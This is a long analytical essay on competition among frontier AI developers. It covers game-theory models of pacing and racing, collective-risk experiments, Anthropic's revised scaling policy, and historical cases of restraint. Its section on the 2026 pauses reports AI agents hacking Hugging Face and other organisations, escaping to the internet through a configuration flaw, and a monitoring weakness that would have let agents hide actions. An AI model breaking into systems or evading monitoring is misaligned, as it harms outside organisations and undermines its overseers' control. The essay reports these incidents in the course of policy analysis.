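Fudenberg and Koh illustrate this with a leader on the safety line, at a capability of 0.20, and a follower at 0.10. Racing at once is worth 0.3448 to the leader. The leader can instead pace while the follower races to catch up, but if the follower keeps racing after that, the leader has to resume racing without its lead. Pacing first is then worth 0.3396, slightly less than racing at once, because the brief period of safety doesn't make up for the lost lead.

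If the follower also paces once the two are level, slowing down is worth about 0.370 to the leader under the formulas. The leader could therefore gain much more than it could lose, and should slow down if it thinks the chance that its rival will pace too is above about 17%. In the stag hunt between Dogwood and Elm, each needed to be 58% sure of the other. The leader risks less by testing its rival's intentions here because its lead is small and it can start racing again as soon as the rival fails to pace. A company that could never recover its position would need to be far more confident.

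Two companies that are exactly level have a harder problem. If only one slows down, the other takes the lead and pushes the frontier above the safety line just as fast. The company that slowed down gives up profits without lowering the total risk.

Once two companies are pacing together, the threat of retaliation gives each a reason to continue. Fudenberg and Koh examine a rule under which both pace until either departs from the agreed path, after which both race for ever. If the danger never rises above the upper cutoff, the rule sustains pacing whenever pacing is worth at least as much to each company as racing from the same point. The threat is credible because, at or below that cutoff, racing is a company's best response to a rival that races. Below the lower cutoff, the threat doesn't work because each company prefers a race to pacing together.

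The punishment raises the risk of a disaster that would ruin the punisher too. After a breach, both companies would do better to forgive each other and start pacing again. A company that expected forgiveness would have less reason to keep pacing, so in practice the threat might be weaker than in the model.

Companies can also cooperate in ways that do not make the world safe. Fudenberg and Koh find that, for some parameter values, two rivals can both earn more by taking turns at risky development, each holding back during the other's turn, than they would by pacing. This arrangement is voluntary and stable, but it exposes everyone else to a danger that pacing would have avoided.

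### When rivals cannot see each other's progress

A company can retaliate only if it notices what its rival has done. AI companies develop models internally before releasing them, so a rival may see only what a company could do some months ago. To study this delay, Fudenberg and Koh assume that each new capability stays hidden for a fixed time and becomes public when the company deploys it.

If one company secretly races while its rival goes slowly, its lead grows until the rival finds out and starts racing too. The rival cannot then close the gap, because both move at the same speed. A longer delay before the rival responds means a bigger lead, and so a stronger temptation to cheat.

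Pacing can survive a longer delay when the danger is greater. If racing companies' profits would double every year and the other values are as before, the formula allows a delay of about ten and a half months at a constant hazard of 0.9, but only six or seven weeks at 0.6. At 0.5, the two companies would have to see each other's work immediately. Above the upper cutoff, pacing can survive any delay. But two level companies may still race if each expects the other to, because neither can lower the risk by slowing down alone.

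In the model, a system creates danger only after its developer deploys it. Developers could lose control of a real system while it was still inside the company, before rivals knew that it existed. (The model's result is one argument for placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, where they could report on progress that rivals can't see.)

*Racing to Ruin* studies a harsher kind of restraint, in which a company that stops can never start again. The danger ends if both companies stop. If each company sees immediately when the other stops, neither continues past the point where a company would stop if it believed its rival was about to stop too. The first to stop there knows that the other will see it and do the same.

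Rivals may stop voluntarily, but too late for it to do much good. In one of the paper's examples, two companies share a market according to their capabilities, and the danger grows as the technology advances. With values that Fudenberg and Koh use for their charts, a company whose rival never got started would stop when the cumulative risk of disaster reached 44%. Two active competitors could continue until it reached 78%, then stop together.

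If news of a rival's stop travels slowly enough, there is an equilibrium in which both companies race forever and disaster is certain. Now suppose each company thinks the other may be a fanatic that will never stop, and the danger is high enough that two reasonable companies would both want to stop immediately. If they trust each other too little, they race to disaster in every equilibrium. With moderate trust, they might either stop at once or race forever. With high trust, endless racing becomes very unlikely.

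Better monitoring doesn't always help. When it's easy to see whether a rival has stopped, each company is tempted to wait for the other to stop first. When trust is moderate, a modest improvement in monitoring can therefore eliminate the equilibrium in which both stop at once. A larger improvement restores it, because a company that stops can then count on its rival to respond quickly.

### What the models leave out

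Both models have two companies, but in reality several companies, in more than one country, are developing frontier AI. Fudenberg and Koh say that part of the argument in *Racing to Ruin* extends to larger groups. The first company to stop knows that the others will see it stop, the second knows the same about those that remain, and so on until the last one prefers to stop as well. This chain holds only if every company reasons correctly and trusts all the others to do the same, so a single developer that refuses to stop would break it.

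The second model also treats the speed of safety progress, g, as outside developers' control. But developers do much of the safety research themselves, and they may move people away from it when a race intensifies. If that cut g from 0.5 to 0.25, the cutoffs would rise to 0.75 and 1.5, and joint pacing that had been sustainable at a constant hazard of 0.6 would no longer be. A race could therefore destroy the conditions for ending it. Developers might also invest more in safety and make joint pacing sustainable, if they didn't leave the work to one another.

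Perhaps the most doubtful assumption is that the companies know how large the danger is and where the safety line lies. If the effective hazard is 0.9 but both companies believe it is 0.4, they will race. One company's mistake may be enough, because a company that underestimates the danger of racing will race even if its rival has judged the danger correctly. Heads of AI companies disagree publicly about these risks, and nobody can show them where the safety line is. Experiments with people give some idea of how much this uncertainty matters.

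### Paying to avoid a catastrophe

The best-known experiment of this kind is by Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues (2008), in *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change*. They gave each student €40 and put them in groups of six. In each of ten rounds, every player paid €0, €2 or €4 into a common fund. If the group's payments over the ten rounds reached €120, the players kept whatever they had left. If not, they lost it all with a probability that the researchers announced in advance. This probability varied between groups, and ten groups played at each level.

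Each player's fair share was €20. The last two columns show what a player could expect to take home if everyone paid that share and if nobody paid anything.

| Chance of losing everything | Groups that reached the target | Everyone pays €20 | Nobody pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5 of 10 | €20 | €4 |
| 50% | 1 of 10 | €20 | €20 |
| 10% | 0 of 10 | €20 | €36 |

At a 10% risk, each player could expect to do better by keeping the money and taking the chance, so the groups that failed were not foolish. This resembles the region below Fudenberg and Koh's lower cutoff. The five failures at 90% are more troubling, because those groups came close to the target, and reaching it would have left players five times better off on average than if nobody had paid. With a severe danger that everyone understood and no outside authority to help, about half the groups succeeded.

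Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, got much better results by letting players talk first. They divided 400 students at the University of Magdeburg into 40 groups of ten. Each player could buy up to ten poker chips at €0.10 and up to ten at €1, and contribute them to the group. Each contributed chip paid every player in the group €0.05, but if the group contributed fewer than 150 chips, everyone lost €15. Before contributing, players proposed a group target and pledged an amount, but neither was binding.

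In some groups, players knew only that the loss would be between €10 and €20. In others, they knew only that the threshold would be between 100 and 200 chips. Some groups faced both kinds of uncertainty. A spinning wheel determined the unknown numbers after everyone had contributed.

When the threshold was known, 18 of 20 groups avoided catastrophe. They did just as well when they didn't know how large the loss would be. In each of the two failures, one player had contributed far less than pledged.

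When the threshold was uncertain, cooperation collapsed. Sixteen of the 20 groups contributed so little that catastrophe was inevitable. The other four still had at least an 80% chance of catastrophe, and all four suffered it when the wheel was spun. The 20 groups contributed fewer than 80 chips on average, although they had proposed higher targets than groups that knew the threshold. When the threshold was known, 98% of players contributed at least as much as they had pledged, but when it was uncertain, most contributed less.

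Incentives explain the difference, because an uncertain threshold turns the stag hunt back into a prisoner's dilemma. If the threshold is 150 and nine players contribute 15 chips each, the tenth can spend €6 on 15 chips and save herself from losing €15. Self-interest is enough, provided she trusts the others to contribute. If the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200, one more expensive chip in that range costs her €1 and lowers the chance of catastrophe by only one percentage point. That saves her 15 cents on average, and the chip pays her another 5 cents. The whole group would gain €2 from the chip, but she would get back only 20 cents of the €1 she spent.

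This weakens the idea that fear alone will hold AI developers back. Nobody knows how capable a system can become before people lose control of it, and developers have neither an agreed range of possibilities nor known odds for each. In a related experiment, reported in *Coordination under threshold uncertainty in a public goods game*, cooperation suffered most when players knew neither the threshold nor the odds of each possible level.

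Barrett and Dannenberg's results suggest that arguing about exactly how bad an AI catastrophe would be may matter less than finding a limit that developers can recognise. Even a vague limit may help, since a later review of such experiments in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* reports that groups cooperate more with an uncertain threshold than with none.

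The climate games may make cooperation between AI developers look easier than it is. In the games, a generous player can buy extra chips to make up for a stingy one, but a careful developer cannot cancel out a rival's dangerous system by going slower. On the other hand, two or three companies may find it easier to agree than ten students who have just met.

### Races in the laboratory

Experiments on an AI race itself are few and recent. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) analysed the choices of 338 people recruited online. Each played a company racing against one other. In every round, players chose either safe development, which moved their company forward one step, or unsafe development, which moved it one and a half steps and brought a larger immediate reward. The race lasted at least five rounds, then had a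 20% chance of ending after each one. The player ahead at the end won 100 points, and the two players shared the points if they tied.

A winner might then suffer a setback and lose everything. The risk depended on how often that player had chosen unsafe development, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%. The researchers registered two predictions before collecting most of the data, but the results supported neither. They had predicted that players would be more careful when the maximum was 90% than when it was 60%, and that people who disliked risk in general would play more safely.

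Fernández Domingos and Han also found other patterns, though they say these findings are exploratory and don't establish cause and effect. When a player was level with a rival and had just played safe, the odds of an unsafe move next were more than 80% higher if the rival had just played unsafely. People who began unsafely tended to continue that way. Players who were ahead seemed to take fewer risks and those behind to take more, but the evidence is weaker than the paper's title suggests. The effect of being ahead was barely significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another.

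A high maximum risk understandably didn't frighten people. In a nine-round race against someone who always plays safe, a single unsafe move is enough to win the whole prize instead of half. Even when the maximum risk is 90%, that one move carries only a 10% chance of a setback, and it raises a player's expected score from 59 to about 99. The experiment gave large rewards for tiny advantages. A race for a decisive lead might do the same, but ordinary competition between AI companies usually doesn't.

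The design has a more basic limitation as a test of shared risk. A setback harms only the player who took the risks, so a reckless player can beat a careful one to the finish but can't destroy them both. The risk is therefore closer to that of driving without a seat belt than to that of losing control of an AI. The experiment suggests that competition can make people careless about their own safety, but it doesn't show whether they would hold back, or retaliate, if a rival's carelessness could kill them too.

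The same limitation affects many of the computer simulations that inspired the experiment. Han, Lenaerts and colleagues use evolutionary game theory, in which simulated players copy whoever is doing well instead of calculating their best move, so successful strategies spread. In *To regulate or not* (2019), safe developers give up some of their payoff to take precautions, while unsafe ones keep it and move faster but risk a disaster. A developer that takes precautions half the time runs half the risk. *Mediating Artificial Intelligence Developments through Negative and Positive Incentives* (2020) acknowledges that the danger in such races falls more on individual developers or users than on everyone together.

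*Evolutionary game theory* (2023), a review of such simulations, describes a middle case in which developers would collectively be better off if all were safe, yet unsafe behaviour spreads. Voluntary restraint fails in this case, and the review concludes that regulation is necessary. In another case, the benefits to society of risk-taking outweigh the risks. According to *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory* (2022), punishing every unsafe developer helps in the first case but suppresses beneficial innovation in the second. Punishing only developers that break a voluntary safety commitment reduces unsafe behaviour without suppressing that innovation.

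Fernández Domingos and Han ran a simulation with four strategies. One always plays safe, one always plays unsafe, and two copy the rival's last move, one after starting safely and the other after starting unsafely. When the maximum risk was 10%, always playing unsafe did best. At 60%, starting unsafely and then copying did best, and at 90%, starting safely and then copying did best. This supports the idea that reciprocity can sustain caution when the danger is high. But the simulation matched the human players best when the researchers added a lot of random behaviour, so many real choices may have had little to do with strategy.

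AI models make poor substitutes for human players. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) had language models play similar races and found that the models differed in how they responded to risk and to their opponents. Some could recall the rules but didn't keep track of the state of the game, and presenting the same game differently could change how they played.

### From €40 to the frontier

A student in the climate games could lose €40, while the head of an AI company may stand to gain billions, lose the company, or die along with everyone else, and it isn't obvious which of these would weigh most. We therefore can't use the games' success rates to estimate how often developers would cooperate, but the comparisons within each experiment are more useful. Barrett and Dannenberg changed one feature of the game at a time and showed that players have an incentive to save their own money when the threshold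 is uncertain. That incentive doesn't depend on the players being students, and higher stakes wouldn't remove it if they made restraint a greater sacrifice as well as making catastrophe worse.

Real developers also have more time to talk. In *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks*, another climate experiment, players did better when they could tell one another how they felt and what they expected. Cooperative players became more willing to persist when contributions were running low, but committed free riders did not change their behavior. In AI, cooperative developers could not make up for the free riders.

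Practice may also help. Anna Dreber, who co-wrote a commentary on the experiment by Milinski and colleagues, told IPS that groups that had failed could learn to do better by playing again. AI developers would get no second try after a catastrophe that killed everyone, but they can practise on smaller decisions, such as whether to delay a model that has failed a safety test, and see whether their rivals take advantage.

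## What has happened when one party held back alone?

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each stopped some of their training for days or weeks, and OpenAI shelved a model it had planned to release. That year Anthropic also withdrew an older promise to pause, because it had come to think that pausing alone could make the world less safe.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary set of rules for managing catastrophic risks, in September 2023. If a model became capable enough to help people make biological weapons, for example, the company would need stricter safeguards against misuse and theft. If the safeguards were not ready in time, the company would pause development and deployment.

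The promise applied whatever other developers did, apart from an exception in a footnote. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund published by the research organisation GovAI, the exception at first covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer on course to cause an imminent global catastrophe. The second version of the policy broadened the exception, letting Anthropic lower its own safeguards if a rival was about to reach one of the policy's danger thresholds without equivalent protection.

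In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy and dropped the promise. Version 3.0 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) attributes the change to "a collective action problem". If one developer paused while others pressed on without strong safeguards, the least careful companies "would set the pace", and the careful ones could no longer do useful safety work. Alder's exit raised the total risk for a similar reason, but Anthropic is a real company and was applying the argument to itself. It conceded that the situation had not yet arisen, but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

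Anthropic now separates what it will do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. It will, for instance, keep its existing protections against chemical and biological misuse and publish regular reports on the risks of its models. Security strong enough to stop a hostile state from stealing a model is now only an industry recommendation, and the company says it cannot commit to following those recommendations on its own.

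Anthropic (2026) also gave reasons that had little to do with competitors. It had hoped that when a model crossed a danger threshold, the evidence would persuade governments and other companies to act. But the thresholds turned out to be unclear. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer show that the risk was low, but these results were not enough to show that it was high. A long laboratory trial was also inconclusive, and more powerful models are available by the time such trials finish. Barrett and Dannenberg's players had similar trouble, cooperating well when they knew where the danger began but badly when this was uncertain.

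The old policy could also give Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because admitting it might force the company to adopt very burdensome safeguards or stop work.

Anthropic's old and new policies could often lead to the same safeguards. Suppose safeguards run from level 1 to level 5, and Anthropic thinks its next model needs level 4. Under the old policy, it started at 4 and could drop to 3 if a careless rival was about to catch up. Under the new one, it starts at 3 and rises to 4 if its rivals do, or if it has a clear lead. With close rivals, it ends up at 3 if they are careless and at 4 if they are careful, under either policy. But if Anthropic can't tell what its rivals are doing, the old policy would leave it at 4, and the new one leaves it at 3.

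### What the policy now requires

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, has an appendix of commitments about competitors. The commitments to delay apply to "highly capable" models, roughly those that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and engineers at a competitive cost, or that double the pace of AI progress.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
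|---|---|
| Anthropic has such a model or soon will, and clear evidence shows that no competitor is close | To delay as long as necessary to make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, unless it loses its significant lead |
| Strong evidence shows that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that case | To match or exceed their overall reduction in risk, delaying if necessary |
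| Strong evidence shows that a competitor has a much better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at a similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

Nothing in the table requires Anthropic to delay when a careless competitor is close behind. Competitors are normally close, as OpenAI's and Anthropic's best models were in Epoch AI's June data, where they were almost level. Anthropic's promise to match careful competitors lapses if even one competitor is careless. It has promised to hold back when it would lose little by doing so or when everyone else is holding back too, which is how a sensible player behaves in a stag hunt.

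Anthropic warns that it will often lack the information to know which situation it is in, so these promises may rarely take effect. The appendix also creates a temptation much like the one Anthropic wanted to remove. A company that must delay only while it has a significant lead has a reason to decide that its lead isn't significant.

Anthropic says it would still "strongly consider pausing" development or deployment to make its models safer, even in cases the appendix doesn't cover. It added a statement to this effect in April 2026 and called that month's changes mostly clarifications. Rivals can't rely on Anthropic to pause when it has promised only to consider it. But the statement leaves Anthropic free to hold back alone, and it has since done so.

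### Did the promise end when it became expensive?

Many people had thought the old promise was binding, and Williams and Freund say that Anthropic failed to correct them. Critics object that a company hasn't really committed to pausing if it can rewrite the commitment when the time comes. In their view, Anthropic kept the promise only until it was about to become difficult to keep.

The company's own account partly supports the critics. In May 2025 it introduced the safeguards the policy then required for its models, and it says their cost was reasonable. It then changed the policy before reaching the levels where it expected the requirements to be much harder to meet.

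But meeting the higher levels would have taken more than giving up profit. Anthropic quotes a RAND report that found security against the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. A company that cares enough about the public can pay for an expensive safeguard, but if nobody can build the safeguard, the company can keep its promise only by stopping, perhaps for years. The critics are right about the timing, but the timing doesn't show that Anthropic was merely protecting its profits.

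Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came to support it. They think Anthropic had three options: keep the promise and pause, at the risk of falling behind; keep the promise but use the footnote's exception, which would have tempted it to play down the danger it was adding; or drop the promise and explain why, which they prefer. They had always doubted that Anthropic would pause, and they say a company does better to be honest than to keep commitments it won't follow.

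Williams and Freund also describe what is lost through the change. A company that had promised to pause would have faced public scrutiny, and perhaps intervention by regulators, if it had released a dangerous model without adequate safeguards. Pausing would also have been a credible warning. A company that reports an unacceptable risk and then justifies going ahead won't get the same reaction. They add that Anthropic could have made more commitments that did not depend on its rivals, such as a minimum number of staff for its safety goals.

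Their argument for honesty is convincing, but it weakens the case for unilateral promises. If even a company founded on safety could not credibly promise to pause alone, its rivals had little reason to slow down because of such a promise.

The policy did influence other companies in a different way. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months, and Williams and Freund count 11 companies that have followed Anthropic. Such frameworks also helped shape laws in California, New York and the European Union. This is better evidence for Amodei's Race to the Top than his stories about recruitment. However, publishing a framework is a much smaller sacrifice for a company than stopping work. The companies that followed Anthropic may also now follow its retreat, and Williams and Freund worry that some will weaken their own commitments without adopting the new risk reports.

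### The pauses of 2026

The promise was no longer in place when the companies had reason to pause. In July, OpenAI's AI agents (models that carry out long tasks by themselves) used stolen credentials and a previously unknown software flaw to break into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*, Hugging Face had detected the intrusion about a week before OpenAI announced that its own AI was responsible. Anthropic then reviewed 141,000 test runs and found that Claude had hacked three other organisations.

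Both companies stopped some of their work afterwards, and more pauses followed in the autumn:

| Company and date | What it stopped | Length | Trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Some training of its latest models | Two weeks, and longer for its largest planned run | The Hugging Face attack |
| Anthropic, August | Outside hacking tests and riskier training environments | Several weeks | Claude's unauthorised intrusions |
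| OpenAI, September | Training, testing and tool use by its most capable models | 11 days | A model gained internet access |
| OpenAI, September | The release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October | Open-ended | The model's unauthorised behaviour |
| Anthropic, November | The main training run for its next model, and general release of new frontier models | At least six weeks for the training run | No incident, according to Amodei |

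On 18 August, OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and error, for models it was preparing for release. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company was also moving resources to safety. OpenAI restarted its largest planned run on 28 August and began to release GPT-6 Astra less than a week later. The pause therefore delayed some work but did not stop OpenAI from releasing a more powerful model.

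Anthropic disclosed its own pause about two weeks after OpenAI. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, called Anthropic the second of the leading laboratories to do so. Anthropic had hacking incidents of its own to deal with, so it might well have paused even without OpenAI's example.

The September pause was broader. OpenAI halted training of its most capable models after a research model exploited a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. The company then had teams of AI agents look for ways out of their restricted environments, and repaired the flaws they found. It resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after stopping, as The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports.

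Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, two days into OpenAI's pause, so customers who wanted a new model that week could still get one. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* notes that Anthropic kept releasing new models throughout the autumn. Anthropic had presumably planned the September release long before, so the timing doesn't show that it was exploiting OpenAI's absence.

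OpenAI has since said that the September pause hurt its competitive position. In Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?*, the company asks for common standards so that developers who spend longer on safety do not lose out to faster ones. It has not shown how large the harm was, and an 11-day pause probably hurt it much less than a lasting one would have.

Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra may have been more expensive, because OpenAI held back a product and not just a stage of research. KTVU reports that the company's researchers had raised safety concerns and that OpenAI wanted to balance the model's capability against its unauthorised behaviour. Shelving a model keeps it away from customers but doesn't by itself prevent accidents inside the company, where the Hugging Face attack began.

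### Faulty brakes

These pauses fit the personal-precaution analogy better than the exit of a whole company does. When a driver finds that her brakes have failed, taking the car off the road protects her and everyone she might have hit, so it is worth doing even if other drivers have bad brakes too.

OpenAI's agents can escape only from OpenAI's computers. The company stopped them and repaired the flaws, which reduced a risk it largely controlled without passing it to anyone else. It also had a selfish reason to act, because another break-in could have damaged its business. Sam Altman said in September that the shift towards safety would have a cost but would be worth it to maintain confidence in American companies, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026).

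If OpenAI prevents an accident of this size, such as a break-in, the world has one fewer, whatever happens at other companies. But its caution may not prevent a catastrophe that kills everyone, because a rival could still cause one.

The analogy is incomplete even for smaller accidents, because much of the harm fell on outsiders. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. A company that counted only its own losses might have resumed training too early.

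Outsiders also had little say in when it was safe to resume. In a pilot review, METR and Redwood Research, which evaluate AI safety, found several weaknesses in OpenAI's systems. One weakness could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched all the flaws affecting the safeguards it was using, but the evaluators had not verified the fixes.

OpenAI's pauses could not fix other companies' safeguards, so they could not have prevented the incidents involving Meta's and Google's AI on KTVU's list. The list includes an intrusion by Meta's AI, disclosed in August, and attacks by Google's Gemini on three companies in May. Google disclosed those attacks only in September, after an inquiry from the Wall Street Journal.

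### Six weeks without an accident

Anthropic's delay in November is a better test of unilateral restraint, because Amodei says no incident prompted it. On 30 November he announced that Anthropic had postponed the start of pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, from November to January. The company would wait longer if it was not satisfied with its safety progress by then. It had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others, according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*.

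Amodei calls a six-week delay "substantial" because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Epoch AI's figures support him. Models since GPT-4 have typically held first place in its index for about seven weeks, so Anthropic could lose the lead because of the delay. But smaller-scale internal research continues and will make up some of the lost time, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026).

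The delay also looks smaller given the company's recent speed. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. Even if all progress stopped for six weeks, the other 46 weeks of the year would bring about as much progress as 92 weeks at the old pace.

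Extra time could still make the next model safer. If a month of safety research makes a system 8% less dangerous, as Gan assumes, six weeks would make it about 11% less dangerous. The benefit to the world would be smaller unless other developers used what Anthropic learned.

Anthropic's shares, which had been trading for less than two weeks, rose 15.9% on the day it announced the delay. This is weak evidence against Russell's belief that investors would remove a chief executive who disarmed alone. A six-week delay is far from disarmament, and the shares might have risen in spite of it, because Anthropic also announced a discovery in cryptography that day, after a weekend of rumours about a breakthrough.

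OpenAI responded within hours with proposals for limits on superintelligence, but not with a delay of its own. By early December, Anthropic was still in the middle of its six-week delay. It is too soon to say whether a rival will use the time to pull ahead.

Anthropic is also testing a smaller restriction. For 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research on more capable successors. Amodei wants an industry-wide waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days for significantly more powerful models. The difference roughly indicates how much longer he thinks Anthropic could wait if its rivals had to do the same.

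The delay came after months of criticism from former supporters of the company. Nolan reports that several prominent safety researchers have broken with Anthropic, some because they believe it has pushed the industry towards AI that improves itself. On the day Anthropic's shares began trading, more than 100 protesters outside its headquarters called for a ban on self-improving AI. They may have influenced the decision, although Amodei describes the delay as Anthropic's own attempt to meet a higher standard.

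### Germ weapons, nuclear weapons and DNA

It will take years to judge the pauses of 2026, but older cases can be judged now. In November 1969 President Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons, whatever other countries did. The country destroyed its stocks over the next few years. In 1972 the Soviet Union signed a treaty banning such weapons, so at first it seemed to have given them up too.

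The Soviet Union secretly expanded its own biological weapons programme, which came to employ tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The Biological Weapons Convention provided for no routine inspections, and Western governments learned how large the programme was only after a senior scientist defected in 1989. Ken Alibek, who helped run the Soviet programme, later wrote that he and his colleagues had not believed that Nixon had ended the American one. They assumed that the Americans had merely hidden their work better.

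The American decision was still defensible. It removed the danger of an accident or theft at American sites, and it helped establish a treaty that most countries appear to have kept. Nuclear weapons also still protected the United States if Nixon was wrong about the Soviet Union. A developer or state that held back from building superintelligence might have no such protection if a rival cheated.

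Restraint brought a much faster response in 1991. On 27 September, President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw its ground-launched short-range nuclear weapons from around the world and take others off its ships. He did not wait for a treaty, but he asked the Soviet Union to take the same steps. Eight days later, Mikhail Gorbachev announced similar cuts. Together the two countries took thousands of warheads out of service.

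Gorbachev had his own reasons to accept. A failed coup in August had raised doubts about who controlled the Soviet arsenal, and the weapons were scattered across republics that were breaking away. Each side feared an accident or theft involving Soviet weapons, and neither had much use for short-range warheads now that the Cold War was ending. Both kept enough long-range missiles to deter an attack. The cuts had no inspection system, and American officials later complained that Russia had not kept all its promises. Bush's offer worked because the Soviets already wanted similar cuts and lost little by making them.

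In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to put DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents into a bacterium that lives in the human gut. He put off the experiment after another biologist warned him that the bacteria might escape and spread. His decision did not delay the field for long. By 1973 Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer had developed a simpler way to combine DNA from different organisms, which many other laboratories could use.

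Berg then tried a joint approach. In July 1974 he and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to postpone certain experiments until they had discussed the dangers. As far as anyone knows, scientists complied. In February 1975 about 150 people met at Asilomar in California and agreed to replace the pause with precautions that were stricter for riskier experiments. The following year, the US National Institutes of Health turned these into rules for the research it funded.

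The request was easy to follow because it named particular experiments, left other research alone and was due to end within months. The field was small, and most of its members depended on public grants and the good opinion of their colleagues. Cohen and Boyer, who had the best chance of pulling ahead, both signed the letter asking everyone to wait. There was also little money at stake. Boyer co-founded Genentech, one of the first companies to build a business on the technique, in 1976, after the pause was over.

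## If others would build it anyway, may a developer build it?

Paul Berg's decision to postpone his experiment in 1971 hardly slowed his field. If he had known this in advance, would it have been acceptable for him to go ahead?

Some of the people who built modern AI have reasoned this way. In May 2015, before he co-founded OpenAI, Sam Altman told Elon Musk in an email that humanity would almost certainly develop AI whatever anyone did, and that if so, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. A lawsuit later made the email public. Geoffrey Hinton, whose research helped make today's systems possible, told the New York Times when he left Google in 2023 that he consoled himself with the normal excuse that somebody else would have done the work if he hadn't.

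It is one thing to claim that holding back would not lower the total risk, and another to claim that a company may therefore build. Getting from one to the other takes several steps:

1. If this company doesn't build the system, someone else will build one that is just as dangerous, just as soon.
2. So the company would not lower the total risk by holding back.
3. Building has no other bad effects that the company could avoid by holding back.
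4. It is permissible to do something that leaves the world no worse than it would otherwise have been.
5. So the company may build the system.

The evidence suggests that the first premise, replaceability, is roughly true of one company's capabilities and less clearly true of its safety work. But someone could accept the premise and still reject the conclusion, by finding other bad effects or denying that only results matter. Someone could also think that a company may build even if doing so adds to the risk, because the benefits are large enough.

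### Others will build it too

In his 1975 paper "It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It" (translated into Polish as *Nie ma znaczenia, czy postąpię tak czy inaczej*, Glover 2003), Glover considers a scientist who takes a job developing chemical and biological weapons. The scientist wishes his country didn't do such research, but says, correctly, that someone else will take the job if he refuses. Glover points out that this excuse would cover almost any wicked job, since somebody can always be found to work as a hired killer. He also thinks the excuse is very hard to refute, especially for consequentialists, who judge acts by their results.

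People say "someone else will" in two different situations. Another company may take this company's place and build the dangerous system, just as another chemist would take a job that the first refused. Or other companies may build their own systems whether or not this one does, in which case this company's system adds another chance of disaster.

An example from Glover shows what is wrong with the excuse when others are also acting. A hundred armed bandits raid a village where 100 people are about to eat lunch, and each bandit takes one villager's meal. A week later they want to do it again but now have moral doubts, which one of them finds a way around. Each bowl contains 100 beans, and nobody would notice losing one bean, so each bandit takes one from every bowl. The bandits go home full and the villagers go hungry, as before, but each bandit can say that he has done no villager any noticeable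 harm.

Glover concludes that someone who causes a hundredth of a noticeable harm should count it as a hundredth, not as nothing. Each bandit has taken a hundredth of a lunch from 100 people, which adds up to one lunch.

Although human extinction is all-or-nothing, a single project can raise its probability by a small amount. Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, argues against ignoring such small chances. If nuclear engineers ignored every one-in-a-million daily chance that a component would fail catastrophically, then with enough components in enough reactors, a catastrophe would happen fairly soon. In the example of Alder, Birch and Cedar, Alder's project raises the total risk from 28% to 31.6% if every project is a separate danger. With eight billion people alive, those 3.6 percentage points amount to an expected loss of nearly 290 million lives. Alder can't excuse this added risk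 by pointing out that Birch and Cedar are dangerous too.

### Two people shoot the same man

The example of the bandits and the beans is less helpful if a replacement is waiting. If one bandit stays at home and a spare bandit takes his place, the villagers still lose all their beans.

Parfit uses a case about doing good to show that replacements matter. A flood has trapped 100 miners, and the lift that will save them rises only if four people stand on a platform. You could be one of the four, or you could save ten other people by yourself. If a fifth person is ready to take your place on the platform, you should leave and save the ten. It would be a mistake to reason that you should stay because your share of the miners' rescue would be 25 lives. Anyone who agrees should accept that the presence of a replacement can also matter when people do harm.

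But when everybody can use this excuse, it can lead to the strange conclusion that nobody did anything wrong. In another of Parfit's cases, two people shoot a man at the same moment, and either bullet would have killed him. Each can truthfully say that the victim would have died anyway, so if we look at the effects of each shot separately, neither person seems to have done wrong. Birch and Cedar would be in the same position if each was about to switch on a system that was certain to kill everyone.

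In 1984 Parfit answered that an act can be wrong because it is one of a set of acts that together do harm, even if it does no harm on its own. He defined the responsible group as the smallest one whose members could have prevented the harm by all acting differently. When two gunmen kill someone, the victim would have lived if the gunmen and a bystander had all acted differently, but the bystander isn't in the responsible group because the gunmen could have prevented the death without him.

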